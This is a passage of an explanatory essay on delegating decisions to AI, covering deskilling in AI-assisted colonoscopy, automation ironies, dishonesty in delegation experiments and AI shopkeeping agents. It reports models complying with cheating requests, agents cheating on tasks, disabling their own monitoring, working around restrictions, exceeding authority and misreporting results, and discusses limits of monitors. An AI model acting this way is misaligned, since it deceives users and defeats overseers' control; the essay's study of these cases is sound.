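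The result for colonoscopies with AI is harder to explain by deskilling. In the same later months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the 28.4 per cent they had found without it earlier, although that difference could be chance. If the software works, it should have made up for much of any decline in the doctors. A change in the patients would have lowered the rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials made AI look better than it is, because using it had already weakened the doctors' unassisted work. Starting AI at randomly chosen dates in different centres would help separate these explanations, since some doctors would work through the same winter without it.

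### Later studies from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures below are the percentages of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

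| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was the only change larger than chance would easily explain. After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study. Pedersen and colleagues think the results may differ because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the last measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, any harm might be temporary. But the Norwegian study did not count polyps under five millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in how often doctors found the smallest ones. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last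 phase.

A Japanese hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, an arrangement closer to the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 of its patients and found no decline in the rooms without AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors lose this skill is therefore weak so far.

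We learn less from these studies about doctors who train with AI from the start, since even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists (doctors who do this work). Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors searched for themselves and consulted the alerts selectively, and most late-career doctors had stopped using the software because they found it distracting. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern is general, doctors delegate the most while they are still developing the skill.

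### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation of how automation could erode skill comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

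Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring an industrial plant to a new level of output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Her knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by adjusting it and seeing what happens.

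She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day. She needs to know what the plant has been doing, too. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manual plants would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Watching is no easier. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator, since the operator is poorly placed to say which of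 its decisions are wrong.

A company may not notice the problem for years, because its first operators learned their skills by running the plant manually. Their successors won't have had that practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Her argument fits the early-career Canadians better than the 19 Polish doctors, who always steered the camera themselves and did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI. Three months of that is hardly long enough to forget a skill practised for decades. If AI did cause the fall, it more likely made the doctors less attentive than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when working without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while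 AI was on. This resembles automation bias, except that it persists when the AI is off. The distinction matters because a doctor could probably correct a lapse of attention much faster than she could relearn a skill.

Bainbridge's remedies include having operators run the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or practise on a simulator. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously. When polyp software misses a growth, though, the screen looks the same as when there is nothing to find. Hospitals could copy her first remedy by switching the software off on some days, but the Polish centres were already doing that for their trial, and it deprives some patients of whatever help the software gives.

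### Whether the person improves the decision

Protecting people's skill would matter less if they added nothing to the decisions they make with AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most research used language models. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

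| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The last two rows are more informative. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73, and the two together 90. The person had the final say in nearly all the systems in the analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Most of the bail judges who overrode a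 risk score seem, like the hotel-review readers, to have been less accurate than the machine.

The comparison slightly understates the value of the combination, because an organisation has to choose between a person and a machine before it knows which will do better. Still, if the explanation is right, human review will reduce accuracy on more tasks as AI improves.

More recent results are similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although these comparisons can't show that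 dividing the task caused the difference. The analysis covers only published, peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is a counterexample. People working alone answered 55.5 per cent of its questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The study attributes this to people's skill at getting information from the model, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a person can add less to a current model that rarely makes a mistake she would recognise. Checking for errors is also the kind of ability Bainbridge expected to fade.

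Colonoscopy studies can't test the software alone, because it can't examine a patient by itself. They can only show whether doctors do better with its help. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026), which covers about 17,600 procedures, found that doctors detected adenomas in 29.5 per cent of patients when they used AI and 27.3 per cent when they didn't, but AI did not increase detection of advanced adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths.

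Averages can also miss the main reason for keeping a person. A doctor who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary cases might still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster. But Bainbridge thought human monitors were least able to catch rare failures. An organisation may still want a person to answer for the decision, but she can't explain it well if she no longer understands the work.

### Practical wisdom as a habit

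Finding polyps is a skill of prediction, so even a clear decline in it would be only indirect evidence about judgment. The broader worry about judgment goes back to Aristotle, who held that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires, by exercising it. People become generous by repeatedly deciding how much to give, to whom and when, at first by following the example of those who give well.

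If Aristotle was right, delegating decisions at work could weaken people's judgment in the rest of their lives too. Adults get much of their practice at work, when they decide whom to hire, which borrower to trust or how severely to punish someone. Each decision they hand to a machine is one less chance to practise. A manager who no longer has to weigh one employee's needs against another's might eventually handle a quarrel between her own children less wisely. This could happen even if the machine treated the employees more fairly than she did.

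Better algorithms would therefore not answer the worry, which leaves it open to a serious objection. If a machine makes fairer loan decisions than a bank manager, leaving the decisions to her means that some people are wrongly refused so that she can develop her moral judgment. They could reasonably ask her to practise elsewhere. She might do so with friends and family or in voluntary work, though people with more free time may not spend it making difficult decisions.

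Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum make a related argument about organisations in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*. They say that people learn both when they form a judgment and when they reflect on the results of acting on it. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they hold that people work out their standards in the course of judging. A loan committee, for example, may discover what it thinks about second chances only when a bankrupt baker applies. In what Brian Cantwell Smith called reckoning, by contrast, values are fixed inputs. Moser and colleagues fear that an organisation that mistakes reckoning for judgment will gradually reduce its values to those it can encode.

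Their essay offers examples rather than data. One is a wearable device that defines health as a set of numbers, which its owner then tries to improve. They describe AI as dependent on predefined rules and goals. That fits a risk score better than a current language model, which can discuss whether a goal makes sense. But Robodebt supports their point about learning, because once officers stopped telephoning recipients, the department no longer heard innocent explanations.

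However, practice alone is not enough. The more experienced bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were not detectably better at assessing risk, and bail judges get little feedback on their decisions. Bainbridge said that operators' knowledge comes from using it and getting feedback. A manager who reviews the results of a thousand automated loans might learn more about lending than one who decides fifty herself and never hears how they turned out. The first manager would miss what she could learn by forming her own judgments, but she would learn much more from reflecting on results.

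### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without much regret, such as handling a horse or working out a square root by hand. Losing a skill can even leave the people it served better off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor finds adenomas in 27 of every 100 patients by herself and 30 with AI, but that relying on AI lowers her unaided figure to 21. If the software works on 98 per cent of days, she finds adenomas in an average of 29.8 patients per 100, so her patients are better off than before. They remain better off as long as it works on more than two thirds of days.

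This calculation holds only if somebody notices when the software gets worse. An update might make it miss flat growths, for example, and doctors who had stopped looking for those themselves would see nothing wrong. A hospital could guard against this by having a few doctors regularly work unaided and comparing their results with everyone else's. Similarly, some mathematicians still know how to calculate a square root by hand, although most people have dropped the skill.

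The comparison with horses and square roots is weaker for valuing and framing. People can check one calculator against another, but to tell whether a machine is pursuing acceptable aims, they need some of the judgment they might be losing. If a whole profession lost that judgment, its members might not notice. Whether people would lose it depends on how much ordinary decisions at work train it.

A long trial could test whether people keep their judgment when a machine makes the decisions. A welfare agency might randomly assign half of its new caseworkers to decide hardship claims themselves and half to approve a machine's decisions, and tell both groups how the claimants fared. After three years, it would take the machine away and give everyone the same unfamiliar claims, including some in which the usual rule leads to an absurd result. Experienced caseworkers would grade the decisions and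 the reasons for them without knowing who wrote them.

If the two groups did equally well, or if the approvers caught up within a few weeks, judging hardship claims would seem to be a skill that people can safely stop practising and later resume. If the approvers missed the absurd results and were still behind after months of practice, the worry about decay would be right for that job. The claim about a whole life needs a further test on a question unrelated to welfare, such as how to divide a dead parent's belongings among three children who don't get on. If the approvers gave worse advice about that too, it would be strong evidence for Aristotle's view.

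## A dice game and a shop: giving an AI a goal instead of a rule

Robodebt's designers told a computer to divide by 26, and the Patriot's programmers listed the signs of an anti-radiation missile. Both instructions were poor, but people had written them down, so investigators could find them. People who use AI agents often state only the result they want, such as a profit, and leave the agent to work out how to get it. This affects both what they are willing to ask for and what the agent does.

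### Ten rolls of a die

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls. Each participant watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are small, but behaviour in this task predicts some real dishonesty, such as fare-dodging on public transport.

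In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple program report for them. People in the first of these wrote a rule for each number on the die ("if it shows a 1, report a 1"). People in the second chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: one honest, one occasionally inflated, and one in which every report was a six. People in the third set a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

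| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participants themselves | 95% |
| By a program following their rules | about 75% |
| By a program trained on examples they chose | about 50% |
| By a program given a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

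To cheat with rules, a participant had to write that a 1 should become a 6, whereas with the dial she only had to turn it towards profit. The dial's setting gave the program a target total between 35 and 60. The program picked one of the ten numbers at random, raised or lowered it, and repeated this until the total matched the target. She had chosen money over accuracy, but the program picked which rolls to misreport, and no person stated a lie. Köbis and colleagues think people hold back from cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and a vague goal lets them avoid spelling out what they are asking for.

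This explanation doesn't account for why honesty was 20 points lower with rules than without a machine, which the researchers had not expected. A rule that turns a 1 into a 6 explicitly tells the machine to lie. Perhaps writing an instruction feels less like lying than reporting a number does.

The 15 per cent figure also depends on the design of the dial. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time. Random choice can't explain the whole result, because at least a third of those who moved away from accuracy went all the way to profit, about twice as many as chance would produce. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the labels. The direction of the effect is convincing, but the dial's design probably affected its size.

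In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, which can be as vague as a dial setting. Participants classed only about a quarter of their instructions as requests to cheat, roughly the same share as with rules, and they requested no more cheating from machines than from human agents. So the chance to be vague is not enough by itself to make most people cheat. Besides being vague, the dial offered "maximize profit" as a ready-made option, which some participants may have taken as permission to cheat.

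### Agents that refuse

The researchers gave the written instructions to a language model, GPT-4, and to 975 people who earned a bonus for following them. They then repeated the experiment with a tax game, in which participants declared their earnings and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The figures below are for instructions that asked for as much cheating as possible, and come from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

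| | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 runs that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Both kinds of agent nearly always followed honest instructions. Their difference on dishonest ones matters because handing a task to another person gives someone else a chance to object. An employee who refuses to falsify a report has noticed that her general duty to follow instructions doesn't extend to this one, and noticing such limits is part of applying the duty. If a machine complies, that chance to object is lost, even if the person giving the instruction is no more dishonest than before.

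Köbis and colleagues tried six ways of making four models refuse to cheat, placing each of three increasingly firm messages either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 usually refused in all six cases. The three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, mostly went on cheating at dice unless the user's request ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. A dishonest user has no reason to add such a ban, so a developer would have to insert it and know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid.

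Developers have since replaced all of these models, and their successors differ greatly in how often they cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) placed AI agents in teams that could cheat on a task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45 per cent of the time when a teammate's message was honest and 98 per cent of the time when it was not. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Two Claude models again never cheated, while the other three models in the main test cheated in 264 of 360 attempts.

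These experiments tested whether agents cheat on their own initiative, not whether they obey someone who asks them to, so the results don't replace the 93 per cent figure. But they make it hard to argue that machines in general lack scruples that people have. A better generalisation is that whoever trains a model has a large say in whether it will refuse. Training is therefore a kind of judgment specified in advance, and most users have no part in it.

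### Less blame for the person who delegates

When the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers on its competitor Lufthansa noticed that fares had jumped. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether delegating a decision to a machine helps people avoid blame.

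In their experiment, 149 people at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another person's payment. The agent was a fellow participant for half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants did. The person whose payment was at stake could raise or cut the decision maker's pay by up to 40 units (4 euros), and set different amounts for success and failure, with and without delegation.

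After a failure, people gave an average of 8.5 units to someone who had relied on her own answers and 13.0 to someone who had delegated to the algorithm. When the agent was human, the averages were 7.3 and 8.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Delegators therefore escaped some blame for failure by using a machine. After a success, delegating to either kind of agent made no clear difference to the amount given.

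The evidence is thin. Feier and colleagues compared delegating with not delegating separately for each kind of agent, and the difference for the algorithm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). They did not test directly whether people treated the two kinds of delegator differently. The advantage was about 44 euro cents, and participants didn't seem to exploit it. 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could be due to chance.

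Another experiment suggests that some people use a machine this way. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who involved the AI gave significantly less. They also tended to think the AI bore more of the responsibility.

The person who set the dial or chose the algorithm could answer for it, so this is not a responsibility gap. The danger is that other people may not ask her to do so.

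### A shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets, and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model (Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius) had instructions to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and to avoid going bankrupt.

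Claudius handled nearly all of the shop's decision-making. It searched the web for products, took requests from staff by chat, chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and kept notes for later. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius had no rules for how large a margin to charge or who deserved a discount.

The shop lost money. Some of Claudius's errors were ordinary factual mistakes, such as telling customers for a while to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also sold tungsten cubes, which were popular with the staff, at a loss because it quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost.

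Other errors seem to have come from what Claudius valued. Staff talked it into one discount after another, and it gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. Its instructions put profit first, but it behaved as if pleasing the customer mattered more. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to agree. If so, Claudius had values from its training as well as its instructions, and the people who wrote the instructions had not allowed for the ones from training.

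The framing was poor too. Claudius offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it agreed and said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It charged $3 for a soft drink that staff could take free from the fridge next door, and kept doing so after a customer mentioned it. When it was offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish drink that sells online for $15, it promised to keep the request in mind. Agrawal and colleagues would call that a lack of opportunity judgment.

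On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius sent a series of emails to the company's security team. It had misunderstood what kind of thing it was, and Anthropic could not explain what had triggered the episode.

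### Putting the rules back

The shop did much better in its second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models ran it, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The shop grew to several machines in three cities, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering.

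Anthropic counts compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and delivery times lengthened, but both became realistic. The company remarks that it had rediscovered why bureaucracy matters. People improved the agent's performance partly by replacing some of its freedom with rules. It is unclear how much the rules contributed, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and the staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

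Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic put a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius as chief executive, with targets to enforce. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so Cash had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius.

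People still had to step in. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known this either, so the case is weak evidence against the model. Claudius made a worse error after an employee reported shoplifting. It tried to hire that employee as a security officer at less than California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It again failed to see where its authority ended when it accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted on a name for Cash, and announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive.

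### The shops of 2026

Andon Labs has since given an agent the authority that Claudius only assumed. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let an agent called Luna "do whatever it wanted with it". Luna posted job ads, interviewed applicants by phone and hired human staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also handles stock, prices and suppliers. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one result in its title.

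Andon Labs started a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of the first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. This was a framing error, because Mona treated the problem as spoilage alone and ignored what the tomatoes were for. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

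Stories like these circulate because they are funny, and they don't show how often Mona or Luna ordered sensibly. The baristas also caught the mistakes easily because a pile of tins is hard to miss. A slightly low price, or an applicant whom Luna wrongly turned down, would leave no such visible evidence.

The shops also make it easy to see what the owner has handed over. A shopkeeper who owns her shop has the right to make it pleasant rather than profitable. Claudius didn't have that right because it didn't own the shop. But the instruction "do whatever you want" comes close to giving it to Luna.

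### Permission that nobody gave

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more serious cases from their own work. OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

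A new employee who finds a door locked usually assumes that somebody locked it for a reason. An agent that has only a goal may treat the lock as just another obstacle. Deciding whether the lock is a deliberate limit or an obstacle is part of framing, and deciding whether "finish the job" covers getting past it is part of applying. Both seem to have failed. Valuing may also have failed, if the agent recognised the limit and put finishing the job above it.

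An agent that misunderstands a limit can behave just like one that disregards it, but a plain reminder should help the first much more than the second. *CheatBench* (2026), which compares nine AI agents, found that adding a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it. Small changes in the goal mattered too. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the researchers changed the goal from beating the best chess programs to demonstrating ability against other players. Misunderstanding therefore appears to explain some of the cheating but not all of it, at least on these tasks.

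Agents also often failed to account for their work to the user. In the impossible coding tasks, only 27 per cent of the cheating attempts ended with a clear explanation of why the task could not be done as set. Users who are misinformed about what an agent did can't accurately explain it to anyone else. *Babysitting AI Agents* lists such misreporting as a delegation failure, along with agents passing work to other agents, or giving them more access, beyond what the user authorised.

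### Who may change the goal

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask what must stay with people when agents do long tasks on their own. They combine a mathematical result with a claim about authority, and the two need to be considered separately.

The mathematical result concerns drift, which occurs when the goal a system is in effect pursuing departs from the one people set. A monitor tries to detect drift by reading the system's internal record, which includes every input, output and log entry available to the system. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to update a piece of software called service A. The agent can reach it only through an alias, a label that the network translates into a real address. In the example, the alias points to service A on Monday and to service B on Tuesday, and both services respond identically.

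1. The agent's record is identical on both days.
2. On Monday it did what its owner wanted, and on Tuesday it changed the wrong service.
3. A monitor that reads only the record receives the same input both times, so it must give the same verdict.
4. One of the two verdicts is therefore wrong.

Adding monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the record, such as an authenticated identity for each service. Li and colleagues call the point where such information enters an anchor. The shop's vote had a similar weakness, because the chat message about a department's preference would have read the same whether or not anyone had voted.

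The result is sound, but it applies only where two such cases can occur, which somebody has to establish for each system. It also doesn't show that the missing information must come from a person, since a sensor or a database could supply it. The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor works, so an expert reading the log would do no better than a machine with the same record.

Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps are all correct with probability at least p to the power L. To keep that bound at or above a target τ, L can be no larger than ln τ / ln p. With a target of one half, this allows 13 steps when p is 0.95 and 68 when p is 0.99. Better agents therefore need less frequent checking, and there is no fixed limit to how far apart the checks could eventually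 be.

Li and colleagues hold that, in systems meant to serve people, only a person or institution with the proper authority may set or revise the goal. This claim would stand even if the agents never made a mistake. An agent can carry out the work, check it and advise on what the goal should be. It can also ask what its owner meant, because clarifying an intention only supplies information. But it has no authority to replace the goal, even with a better one.

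This is a normative premise, and neither the alias example nor the formula supports it. It follows fairly directly from the restriction to systems that serve people, because a system that chose its own purposes would no longer be serving anyone in the intended sense. Someone who thinks a wise enough machine should choose its own purposes would reject that restriction, and Li and colleagues offer little to persuade her. They also leave society to judge whether the people in authority have set a legitimate goal.

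Li and colleagues say that routine decisions can be delegated as long as the connection to human authority is not severed. Andon Labs authorised Luna to do whatever it wanted, so everything Luna does can be traced to a human decision. But keeping authority seems to require more than that initial authorisation. Andon Labs would also have to be able to find out how Luna had interpreted the shop's purpose, and to change that interpretation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a cruder attempt to cut the connection, Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip.

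### What reaches the person who signs

An owner who keeps full authority over the goal can still approve something she would have refused had she known more. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) offers a theory of how this happens in large organisations, where analysts and AI systems shape the options before an executive sees them.

Suppose an analyst at the ferry company concludes that a second ship is the best investment if summer bookings hold up and the shipyard delivers by May, but says she is only moderately confident. An AI system accurately summarises her twenty-page report in one page. A manager then cuts that page to three lines, and the board reads only that the analysis favours a second ship. Nobody has made an obvious error, but the board no longer sees the two conditions or the analyst's doubt.

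Hill calls this loss qualification attrition. It leaves what he calls a formation–authorisation gap between what somebody would need to know to commit the organisation responsibly and what the person with authority can see, understand and question. A short summary need not cause this gap, because a condition such as "only if the yard delivers by May" fits on one line. A long report can bury the same condition. The problem is older than AI, but Hill argues that AI adds more intermediate versions, produces them faster and makes each one look complete.

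Hill's remedy has four parts. An organisation should limit what AI may be used for, test the assumptions behind how a problem is presented, rely on each contributor in proportion to the evidence of its competence, and make sure whoever approves a decision can question, refuse and explain it. The second part is a way to protect framing, and the fourth is answering. He doesn't expect executives to inspect every output. For routine decisions, they can exercise their authority earlier by approving the thresholds and exceptions.

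Hill's theory is conceptual and has no data behind it, but he does say what would count against it. If poor analysis and misplaced trust explain bad decisions just as well, the gap adds nothing to the explanation. He predicts that the risk of acting on inadequate grounds rises with the gap, even when the analysis is equally good and everybody relied on it sensibly. Researchers could check this by following the same conditions from the first draft to the board paper. Some would probably be lost, as they were before AI. It is less clear whether AI makes this worse, because a director can also ask a language model which conditions the board paper left out, provided the model can read the original.

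Hill's account supplies something missing from Li and colleagues' account. Li and colleagues want people to keep the authority to set and revise goals. A company's board can hold that authority alone, yet the three lines in front of it may already have determined what it will choose.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios reported on 25 November, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will do so, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both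 spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

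The companies' stated positions are closer than the headlines suggest, since none of the three executives defended letting AI govern. The view attributed to some Anthropic employees is the real alternative, and it conflicts directly with Li and colleagues' premise. Amodei's distinction is much like theirs between carrying out a goal and setting it. The distinction is clear at the extremes but less so for a self-driving car, which has to trade its passenger's time against a pedestrian's safety. If told to "get there quickly," the car makes that trade itself unless somebody has already decided how much risk the pedestrian should bear.
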